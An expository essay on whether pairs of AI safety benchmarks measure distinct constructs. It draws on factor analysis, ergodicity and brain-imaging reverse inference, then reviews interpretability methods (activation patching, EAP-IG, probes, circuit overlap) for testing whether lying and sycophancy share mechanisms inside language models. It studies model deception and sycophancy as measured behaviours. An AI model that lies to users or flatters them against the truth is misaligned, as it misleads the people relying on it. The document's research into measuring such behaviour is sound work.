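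Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes a related objection to Thomson's later theory of the mind, which replaced the dice with small mental elements called "bonds". Tredoux argues that if any bond can help with any problem, then bonds are just general ability divided into parts. The paper adds that hard problems need steps in a certain order, which independent bonds can't provide. These are good objections to the theory as an account of how people think, but they don't affect the dice example, which only had to show that inferring a common cause from correlations can fail.

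Psychologists still disagree over the two pictures. *Process overlap theory*, described in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is a modern relative of Thomson's view. It holds that each test question needs several mental processes and that no single process is needed for all of them. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, such a view implies that the correlations between tests would disappear if each test measured only one attribute, but such tests seem impossible to make. A safety benchmark that measures only one attribute seems just as unlikely, because a benchmark can't measure a model's honesty if the model can't follow the prompt.

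According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. Cosma Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agree that correlations can't distinguish the two, and contrast correlational evidence with knowledge of the causal mechanisms. Researchers have little such knowledge about people, but they can obtain some about a model with open weights.

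### Differences between models and processes within one

Neither Thomson nor Spearman could tell from a table of correlations what mental processes any one boy used. *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* gives the example of Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the series in working memory, tries out a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is a concept for explaining differences between people, such as why Einstein scores higher than someone else, and isn't one of the steps he took to reach the answer.

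Equal scores can also come from different processes. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same question, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't picture a shape rotating. The 2003 article describes a more extreme case, a simulation by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which people had different internal structures, so that one person's behaviour followed a single factor, another's followed two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the group's data very well, though it was wrong for most of the individuals.

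Molenaar borrowed the term *ergodic* from thermodynamics to describe processes for which results for a group carry over to its members. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that a process is ergodic if it is stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning those properties are the same for every individual. Molenaar and Campbell argue in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions.

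When they fail, the results at the two levels can even have opposite signs. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives typing as an example. Anyone makes more mistakes when they have to type faster, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better at typing.

Language models meet the first condition, stationarity, better than people do. A model with fixed weights that answers each prompt in a fresh conversation doesn't learn, tire or remember the previous question, so it is about as stationary as a test-taker can be. Homogeneity is harder to assume because developers use different data, architectures and post-training methods, and sycophancy might be a single mechanism in one company's model and three in another's. A finding that models which lie more also flatter more doesn't imply that lying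 and flattery depend on the same heads within any one model, or vice versa. An overlap found in Llama 3.1 8B may not exist in a model from a different family.

Borsboom's definition of validity is hard to use as a justification for looking inside models, because it concerns differences between test-takers that cause differences in scores, whereas most work on components examines one model at a time. Borsboom and his co-authors held in 2003 that a latent variable could cause differences between people without causing anything within a single person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable must act within individuals if it is a cause at all. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with making clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, the case for studying components is straightforward,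 but if Borsboom's earlier position is right, a researcher has to connect components within a single model to differences between models.

Connecting processes within individuals to differences between them is hard in psychology but feasible with models. A researcher could measure how strongly a mechanism acts in each of many models and check whether this predicts their scores. Or the researcher could strengthen the mechanism in one model and see whether its scores come to match those of more sycophantic models. Comparisons between individuals can also reveal processes within them, as when scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with nonsmokers. Borsboom and Haslbeck advise stating a theory precisely enough that it predicts a pattern at each level, then testing both patterns. The theory that one tendency to please lies behind both lying and sycophancy can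 be tested this way, because it predicts shared components within a model and, provided that the tendency varies between models, correlated scores across them.

### Four combinations

Since correlation and overlap are separate facts, two benchmarks can have any combination of them.

| | High overlap within models | Low overlap within models |
|---|---|---|
| **High correlation across models** | One mechanism affects both scores, or both tasks use parts that nearly every task uses | Separate mechanisms that training tends to strengthen together |
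| **Low correlation across models** | A shared mechanism that hardly varies between models, or that affects the two scores in conflicting ways | Separate mechanisms that vary separately |

If scores on an honesty benchmark and a sycophancy benchmark were highly correlated, and models used many of the same internal components for both, it would be hard to argue that the benchmarks measure two constructs. The main alternative explanation is that the shared components do something generic, such as reading English or choosing between options A and B, and that general capability produces the correlation. Researchers can check this by measuring how much these components overlap with those used for tasks unrelated to honesty or sycophancy.

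Two benchmarks can be highly correlated but share few components, as in the case with 40 separate components and a correlation of .69. One benchmark would then predict the other well as long as developers kept training models in much the same way, so an evaluator who only wanted to rank this year's models could drop one of them. But a developer who worked only on reducing sycophancy could improve that score without making the model any more honest, and an evaluator who had dropped the honesty benchmark wouldn't notice.

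When the correlation is low and the overlap is high, scores alone mislead in the other direction. One possible reason is a lack of variation, as with the equal rods. Another is that shared components can help on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Thomson's formula extends to this case easily. If *p* shared components push the two scores in the same direction and *q* push them in opposite directions, then

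r = (*p* − *q*) / √(*ab*)

Suppose two benchmarks depend on the same 20 components. If ten components raise both scores and ten raise one score while lowering the other, the correlation is zero even though the overlap is complete. If all 20 raise one score and lower the other, the correlation is −1. A component that responds to any sign of danger could have this opposite effect, making a model better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones that sound alarming. That would fit the negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores. A researcher therefore needs to know whether a component raises or lowers each score, as well as whether both tasks use it.

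Low correlation between scores, together with low overlap in internal components, is the best evidence that two benchmarks with different labels measure different things. If the benchmarks have the same label, this result means that the label at best names a composite. Both conclusions need some caution, because overlap will also appear low if it is measured in the wrong parts of the network.

### The precedent from brain imaging

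Neuroscientists have been making inferences of this kind from brain scans for decades, with mixed results. Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues scanned people while other players left them out of a computer ball game called Cyberball. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, exclusion activated the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and part of the right prefrontal cortex. Since these areas are associated with the distress of physical pain and its regulation, the researchers proposed that the brain processes social pain in the same network.

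The proposal had a plausible rationale. *The optimal calibration hypothesis* argues that exclusion from the group was so dangerous for our ancestors that evolution reused the alarm for injury, which would have required fewer resources than developing a second one. It also notes that people describe rejection in words for physical pain.

Russell Poldrack (2006) criticised the step from brain activity to mental process, which he called *reverse inference*. Experiments show how likely a region is to be active during pain. The proposal needs the opposite, which is how likely it is that someone is in pain given that the region is active. By Bayes' theorem,

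P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) × P(pain) / P(active)

As an invented example, suppose half of all experiments involve pain and a region is active in 80% of those. If it is also active in 60% of the experiments without pain, seeing it active raises the probability of pain only from 50% to 57%. If it is active in just 10% of the others, the probability rises to 89%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how selective the region is. Similarly, if a model uses the same attention head when it lies and when it gives in to a user, but also uses that head to do sums, the overlap is very weak evidence that the two behaviors reflect the same construct.

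Research on social pain has struggled to show that the brain activity it measures is specific to social pain. In Cyberball, players expect to receive the ball, so exclusion also violates their expectations. *The salience of self, not social pain* cites work in which activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate tracked violated expectations more closely than it tracked the quality of the social feedback. The basic finding has also been unreliable. One meta-analysis found reliable activity during rejection in the anterior insula but not in the dorsal anterior cingulate, and another, of 40 whole-brain studies, found it in neither region.

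Even a solid overlap between regions would not have settled the question. Each voxel, the smallest unit in a brain scan, contains a very large number of neurons, so two different processes can activate the same voxels. Woo and colleagues (2014) found that physical pain and social rejection produced different fine-grained patterns of activity within the overlapping regions. Two behaviours in a language model could likewise use the same heads but depend on different directions in the heads' output.

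*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* reached a similar result for a different pair, physical pain and the sight of someone else's pain, and explains why earlier studies had concluded that the two were the same. Many of those studies had looked only for similarities. Most had compared pain with loosely matched control conditions, so the overlap could have come from attention, arousal or unpleasant feeling in general. Most had also looked at whole patches of activity without examining the patterns inside them. A researcher comparing safety benchmarks would make all three mistakes by contrasting sycophantic answers with neutral text, contrasting lying with neutral text, and then counting the heads that appear in both lists.

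Brain imaging mostly records which regions are active, and a region can be active without contributing to the behaviour being studied. In a language model, researchers can test whether an attention head contributes by removing its output, or replacing it with the output from another run, and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the behaviour depends on the head, but the head may not be specific to that behaviour. Removing a part that the model needs for reading English, for example, would damage performance on every benchmark.

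### One mechanism, many constructs

The most general objection to this approach is that mechanisms and constructs need not correspond one to one. For example, an attention head that carries a user's doubt forward to the model's next answer would contribute to sycophancy when the user is wrong and to open-mindedness when the user is right. Two models could also show the same construct through different mechanisms. One might avoid falsehoods because it keeps track of what is true and reports it, and the other because it has learned a separate habit for each topic. If both are reliably honest, it seems odd to deny that they share honesty because their mechanisms differ.

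The objection refutes the view that constructs are the same by definition if they share components, but it is weaker if shared components are just one piece of evidence about what causes the scores. If weakening the head that carries doubt made a model resist true corrections as well as false ones, sycophancy and open-mindedness would still be different concepts. But the result would show that a benchmark containing only false corrections measures, at least in part, how sensitive a model is to any correction. Evaluators should want to know this before praising a model for a high score, since the model may also resist true corrections.

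The variety of mechanisms matters less than it first appears, because researchers compare benchmarks within one model at a time. They test whether two benchmarks both depend on whatever produces honesty in that model. This can be true in two models even if they produce honesty in entirely different ways. Researchers can then count the models in which the two benchmarks overlap, without matching attention heads across models.

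A harder case is a single model that has several mechanisms for the same construct. If honesty means that the model doesn't assert what it believes to be false, two benchmarks might both measure honesty and still share almost no components. This low overlap would be irrelevant to measuring how often the model lies in the situations the benchmarks cover, but it would be a warning that training against lies on one benchmark might not prevent lies on the other, because the training might change one mechanism and miss the rest.

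## How is overlap inside a model measured?

Most studies of overlap follow roughly the same procedure. For each of two tasks, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour they want to study, and run the model on each prompt. They score each component by how strongly it is related to the difference between the two runs in a pair. They then list the highest-scoring components for each task and compare the two lists. Finally, they remove or alter the components that appear on both lists to see whether both behaviours change.

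Choices at every step can turn a high overlap into a low one. The prompts deserve the most attention, because no later formula can correct a pair of prompts that contrasts the wrong thing.

### What the prompts contrast

Each score reflects a difference between two runs, so a component scores zero if it does exactly the same thing in both, even if the model couldn't answer without it. This helps keep components that only process English off the list. It also means that what the list represents depends on which two runs are compared.

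For example, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) paired each multiple-choice science question with a copy whose options were reordered so that the letter of the right answer changed. Because both prompts require the same science, the scores will tend to favour components that identify the right letter over components that supply the scientific knowledge, even though the benchmark is meant to test that knowledge.

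Safety behaviours raise the same problem. To compare sycophancy with lying, Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used prompts in which a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The user is wrong in one version and right in the other. For lying, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false, and again the statement is wrong in one version and right in the other. Pandey measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered at all. So the sycophancy pair doesn't contrast giving in with standing firm. It contrasts a user who is wrong with a user who is right, and a head that registers false claims could reach the top of both lists even in a model that never flatters anyone. (Pandey is open about this for lying, and uses the word only for a signal that separates true assertions from false ones.)

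Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to isolating the behaviour. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They contrasted cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Each pair used the same question and biography but different preferred answers, so even this contrast doesn't fully isolate the behaviour.

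Two tasks can also share components because their answers take the same form. When both tasks end in "yes" or "no", the shared components might evaluate the evidence in both, or they might only produce the "yes" or "no". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this ambiguity in its own comparison. The same ambiguity applies to Pandey's two tasks, because both require a verdict on a claim.

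A dataset can also mix behaviours that the model produces in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately combined addition problems with puzzles about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it could reproduce alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, though scores can fall outside that range. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −.17 on the puzzles and the puzzle circuit scored .12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit found on the mixture scored .92 on addition and .70 on the puzzles. About 70% of its connections came from only one of the two separate circuits. A sycophancy dataset that mixed abandoned answers with praise for weak essays could likewise yield one convincing circuit, even if the model used a different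 mechanism for each.

### Scoring the components

The cheapest score for an attention head is the size of the change in what it writes to the residual stream. Pandey calculates it as

*w* = ‖*W*(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻)‖

Here *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ are the head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, and the matrix *W* converts them into what the head adds to the stream. The double bars mean a vector's length. If a head adds (3, 0, 1) on average when the user is wrong and (0, 4, 1) when the user is right, the difference is (3, −4, 0) and the score is 5.

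A head can write a lot without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use what it writes. Some heads also write far more than others for reasons unrelated to the task. In Gemma 3 27B, Pandey found that heads in the first layer wrote about 100 times as much as heads elsewhere and dominated the rankings for both sycophancy and lying. The two tasks shared 8 of their top 15 heads, but what the top heads wrote for one task was almost unrelated to what they wrote for the other.

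*Activation patching* measures an effect on the answer. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and records the change in some measure of the answer, *m*:

effect = *m*(with the copied activation) − *m*(without it)

A common choice for *m* is the model's score for "yes" as the next token minus its score for "no". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other takes over. A researcher who used only noising would therefore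 leave both off the list. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the results can also depend on the choice of *m* and on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

Write size correlates only moderately with these effects. Pandey found correlations of .41 to .61 in three small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy and lying shared 21 of their top 32 heads ranked by write size, but only 3 of their top 15 ranked by patching.

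Patching is slow because each component needs its own run. It is slower still for *edges*, the connections between components, of which even the tiny GPT-2 small has 32,491. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation *a* on the clean prompt and *a*′ on the corrupted one, the estimate is

score = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

The loss *L* rises as the model's original behaviour gets weaker, and the gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* is the rate at which *L* changes when *a* changes slightly. The formula assumes that this rate stays the same from *a* to *a*′. The version for edges uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) needed only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model to score every edge.

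The assumption of a constant rate can fail badly. Suppose a component outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss is 0 when this output is above 2 and rises by 1 for every unit below 2. Replacing 3 with 0 would therefore raise the loss by 2. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and the component is left off the list.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over *m* steps on the way from the corrupted input *x*′ to the clean input *x*:

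score = (*a*′ − *a*) · (1/*m*) × sum over *k* = 1 to *m* of ∂*L*/∂*a* at *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)

In this formula, *m* is the number of steps, and Hanna and colleagues use five. If the component's output in the example changes linearly with the input, the five steps fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradients there are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0, which average −0.6. The score is (0 − 3) × −0.6 = 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

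Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with plain attribution patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On most of them, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well, and on some much better. But both methods are approximations, and on a task in which the model has to work out who received an object, their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from real patching recovered over 80%.

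All these methods also require choosing which answer to explain. If *L* concerns the correct answer, the scores identify components that would produce that answer, and these may not be the ones that produce the model's actual answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the model's own answers to two versions of a problem and scores components by how much they make the model favour one answer over the other. That seems better for lying and sycophancy, where the wrong answer is the one of interest.

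The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks using EAP-IG and a related method, RelP, which changes how the gradient is computed. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of .23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged .56. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scoring method is stated and is the same for both tasks.

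### Eight ways to compare two tasks

| Measure | Calculation | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | Components on both lists ÷ length of one list | The same components rank near the top for both tasks |
| Jaccard index | Components on both lists ÷ components on either | The same, and it also works for lists of different lengths |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between all components' scores | The two tasks put the whole set of components in a similar order |
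| Cosine | Agreement in angle between two directions | The two tasks change activations in the same direction |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | The same, giving more weight to directions in which activations vary more | Two directions sort the model's real activations alike |
| Probe transfer | Accuracy on one task of a probe trained on the other | The model represents something about both tasks in the same readable form |
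| Shared features | Shared fraction for sparse autoencoder features | The same learned features respond in both tasks |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Performance on one task using only the other's circuit | One task's circuit can carry out the other task |

### An example with 208 heads

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with eight attention heads each, or 208 in total. Pandey sets each list's length to the square root of the number of heads, rounded up, which gives 15. If both lists were random, each head on one list would have a 15 in 208 chance of being on the other, so the expected number of shared heads would be 15 × 15 / 208 = 1.08.

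| | 13 heads shared | 5 heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared fraction** | 13/15 = .87 | 5/15 = .33 |
| **Jaccard index** | 13/17 = .76 | 5/25 = .20 |
| **Multiple of chance** | 13/1.08 = 12.0 | 5/1.08 = 4.6 |

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across the two lists, which is 30 minus the number shared. In comparisons with sycophancy, Pandey found 13 shared heads when the other task involved judging correctness and 5 when it didn't.

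Two random lists would share five or more heads only about once in 500 tries, so even the lower overlap is statistically significant. It is probably not interesting, though, because five shared heads fall within the *baseline overlap*, the amount found between tasks with no construct in common. For Pandey's control tasks, which concerned sentiment and topic, this baseline was four to seven times chance.

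Random lists are too weak a baseline, partly because important heads cluster in certain layers. If only the later half of the heads mattered to any task, the expected number shared would be 15 × 15 / 104 = 2.16, and 13 shared heads would be 6 times chance instead of 12. To allow for this, Pandey also compares the overlap with lists shuffled within each layer. Shuffling within layers doesn't account for general-purpose heads, which would appear on every task's list, so it can't replace a comparison with unrelated tasks.

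The overlap that can be detected between two tasks also has a ceiling. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates it by splitting one task's prompts into two halves, finding a circuit for each half, and measuring the overlap between the two circuits. This estimate serves the same purpose as the reliabilities in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If the circuits from two halves of the sycophancy prompts shared only 13 of 15 heads, then 13 heads shared with lying would be the most overlap one could expect to detect.

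### Why multiples of chance mislead

With *N* components, *K* on each list and *s* shared, the multiple of chance is

*s* / (*K*²/*N*) = *sN*/*K*²

When *K* is close to √*N*, the overlap as a multiple of chance is approximately the shared fraction times √*N*. The overlap between two identical lists would be about 14 times chance in a model with 208 heads and about 71 times chance in a model with 5,120. In Pandey's data, sycophancy and lying share two-thirds of their top heads in both Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, but this overlap is 25 times chance in the Gemma model and 47 times chance in the Qwen model. Gemma 2 2B has a higher shared fraction than either, but its overlap is only 12 times chance.

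Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse because they have so many features. In Pandey's results, sharing 24 of the top 100 features is 39 times chance in Gemma 2 2B and 157 times chance in Llama 3.1 8B, where the dictionary is four times as large. The Llama figure is for sycophancy and the sentiment of film reviews, so it is closer to a baseline than to proof of a common mechanism.

Even within one model, the multiple of chance depends heavily on how long the lists are. In Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy and lying share 2 of their top 10 features, or 1,311 times chance, and 229 of their top 500, or 60 times chance. The shared fraction more than doubles while the multiple falls by 95%. Shared fractions aren't perfectly comparable between models, since chance alone gives 7% overlap with 208 heads and 1.4% with 5,120. This difference is small next to the overlaps that studies report.

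Rank correlation uses every component, so it does not require choosing a list length. But most components hardly matter to either task, and agreement about the unimportant ones can dominate the result, a criticism Hanna and colleagues make of correlations over all edges. In Phi-4, Pandey found a rank correlation of .89 between sycophancy and lying on instruction, although the two tasks shared only 10 of their top 40 heads. A useful compromise is to plot the shared fraction for the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, as Hanna and colleagues do to compare scoring methods.

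### Comparing directions

Two tasks can share heads that write different things, so researchers also compare directions. A task's direction *d* is usually the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on the other. The cosine between two directions is

cos(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (*d*₁ · *d*₂) / (‖*d*₁‖ × ‖*d*₂‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a cosine within about .02 of zero. Pandey's figure of .44 for sycophancy and lying is far outside that range, but real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which alone can make differences between averages line up. When Pandey repeated the calculation with 500 random permutations, 5% of the cosines were above .38, which is only slightly below .44.

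Plain cosine can also be too low. It counts every dimension equally, including thousands in which activations barely change. Ying and colleagues therefore use a *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

The vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the directions that two probes read. For example, a model might have only two dimensions, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. If *w*₁ is (1, 3) and *w*₂ is (1, −3), their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −.80, so the probes seem almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = .83, because the probes agree in the dimension where activations vary most.

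The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data, so it is not very surprising that it closely predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. It accounted for 98% of the variation in Ying and colleagues' results, compared with 56% for plain cosine.

Researchers can also measure probe transfer directly. They train a probe on one task, apply it to the other without retraining, and calculate its AUC, which is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Good transfer shows that the model represents something about both tasks in the same form, though this could be something incidental, such as how surprising a statement is. An AUC far below .5 means that the probe separates the cases but with the labels reversed. Ying and colleagues got about .28 from a probe trained on prompts that asked the model to play a dishonest person, where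 a true statement counted as the lie.

If a probe trained on one task fails on another, that is weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common. A probe uses whatever mixture of signals works best on its training data, and some of those signals may exist only there. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, so the datasets shared a direction that training on one at a time had missed.

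### Can one task's circuit do the other task?

*Cross-task faithfulness* tests a circuit on a task for which nobody selected it. To test task B's circuit on task A, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt from task A, but replaces the activations on every edge outside B's circuit with those from A's corrupted prompt. Only the list of edges comes from task B. The result is

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted))

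Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 with only the circuit intact. Then *F* = 4.5/6 = .75, so the circuit preserves three-quarters of the behaviour.

Unlike the overlap of two lists, faithfulness can depend on which task's circuit is tested on the other task. Hanna and colleagues compared naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") with naming a category ("diamonds, and other"). The two circuits' components had a Jaccard index of .58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of .61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only .20 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and faithfulness correlated at .86, mostly because circuits with very low overlap failed on each other's tasks and circuits with very high overlap succeeded. At moderate overlaps, where interpretation is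 most needed, the Jaccard index predicted little about faithfulness.

A low Jaccard index doesn't guarantee independence either. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) suggests that a few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, which a simple count of shared edges would miss. High faithfulness could also be due to a circuit's size, because a large circuit may contain enough of the model to do many things. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it also did moderately well on grammar and gendered pronouns. Researchers should therefore compare circuits of similar size, or at least report the sizes.

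### Same place, same information, same effect

Reports of overlap often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that the same components are active in two tasks, that they write the same information in both, and that they cause both behaviours.

Shared fractions, Jaccard indices and rank correlations of write size support only the claim that the same components are active. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that instructions and worked examples of the same task share 73% of a certain type of head, but notes that a head used for different tasks often produces different outputs. Pandey's comparison of factual sycophancy with agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, is an example. The same heads ranked highly for both, but the directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines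 below .14.

Cosines, probe transfer and shared features are evidence about what information a model represents, but they can't establish that the model uses it, because a probe can detect a signal that has little to do with how the model chooses its answer. Ying and colleagues extracted a direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, then shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along it while the model answered factual questions. This slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, whereas most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened it.

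Patching and attribution scores are closer to evidence of a shared cause, since a component on both lists has an estimated effect on both tasks. But it can affect each task in a different way. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models a few facts about which points in a diagram had arrows between them, then asked about one of the facts. By adding a fixed vector to the early activations, they made the model answer a second question while the prompt still contained the first. Later heads that had responded mainly to the first fact now responded mainly to the second, and their influence on the components after them changed too. A comparison of lists would have counted these heads as shared. The tasks are artificial, but that is no reason to assume that the heads behind lying and sycophancy are less flexible.

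To test for a shared cause, researchers change the shared components and measure both behaviours. As a control, Li and Subramani remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and Pandey also matches the heads by the size of their output weights. Replacing an activation with its average is often safer than replacing it with zero, which the rest of the model may never normally receive. Li and Subramani also calculate a *specificity gap*, the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit minus the average it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that removing the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

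The theory of a single tendency to please passes this test if weakening the shared heads reduces both lying and sycophancy by more than weakening a matched set of heads does, and leaves unrelated tasks mostly intact. If only sycophancy falls, either the shared heads don't cause both behaviours in that model, though they may still carry information present in both tasks, or other heads have taken over their part in lying. Restoring the shared heads in a run with everything else corrupted can help to rule out the second possibility.

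## When does overlap reflect a shared ability?

Nobody knows in advance whether lying and sycophancy have a common cause inside a model, so comparing them can't show whether a measure of overlap works. Tasks whose relation is already clear provide a better check. For example, adding numbers written as digits should have more in common with adding numbers written as words than with choosing between "is" and "are". If a measure can't detect this difference, there is little reason to trust its results on honesty.

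### Two tasks and one procedure

Some of the first evidence came from GPT-2 Medium, a small open model from 2019. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared how it performs two tasks. One is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Paul went home, and Paul gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. The other is to give the colour of one of three coloured objects that the prompt describes on a table. The tasks look different, but both require the model to copy the right word from several candidates in the prompt.

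The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a head's effect on a chosen later part of the model. They found the heads that most affected the answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on back through the layers. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both (a Jaccard index of .78). In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred before ("Paul", or the object in the question), and late "mover heads" copy a word into the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these steps. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer heads" give them information about which object the question is about.

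GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the probability of any word it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 93.7%. The gain is less impressive because the researchers used their knowledge of the wrong answers to direct the heads. Changing the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence that the heads work together in the same way in both tasks. A list of shared heads couldn't have shown this.

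Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to be different. The circuit for giving a plausible final year for a war had 18 components, of which three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both. These fractions, from 17% to 25%, aren't directly comparable with the .78, because they have a different denominator and include MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out. Still, the gap is too large for these differences in method to explain fully. The four components shared by the capital-city circuit were all mover heads, which makes sense because that task also ends with copying information into the answer.

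The overlap was much lower in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task's answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the important heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so it may use different ones for different tasks. Judged by the number of shared heads, the two tasks would look closely related in one model and unrelated in another, even if both models solve them in much the same way.

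### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind can't distinguish a shared procedure from parts that every task needs. They compared six tasks in five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Of these sets, CopyColors asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt, while ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions.

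For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers listed the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components on at least half of these lists. They then measured *reuse*, the share of a single prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They also set each circuit's activations to zero to calculate its specificity gap, the extra drop in performance on a task when its own circuit is disabled.

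| Parts and scoring method | Median reuse across prompts | Mean specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG** | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| **Heads and MLP blocks, RelP** | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| **Neurons, EAP-IG** | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| **Neurons, RelP** | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. When circuits were found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. An evaluator would therefore learn very little from finding that sycophancy and lying have similar circuits of this kind, because addition and science questions do too.

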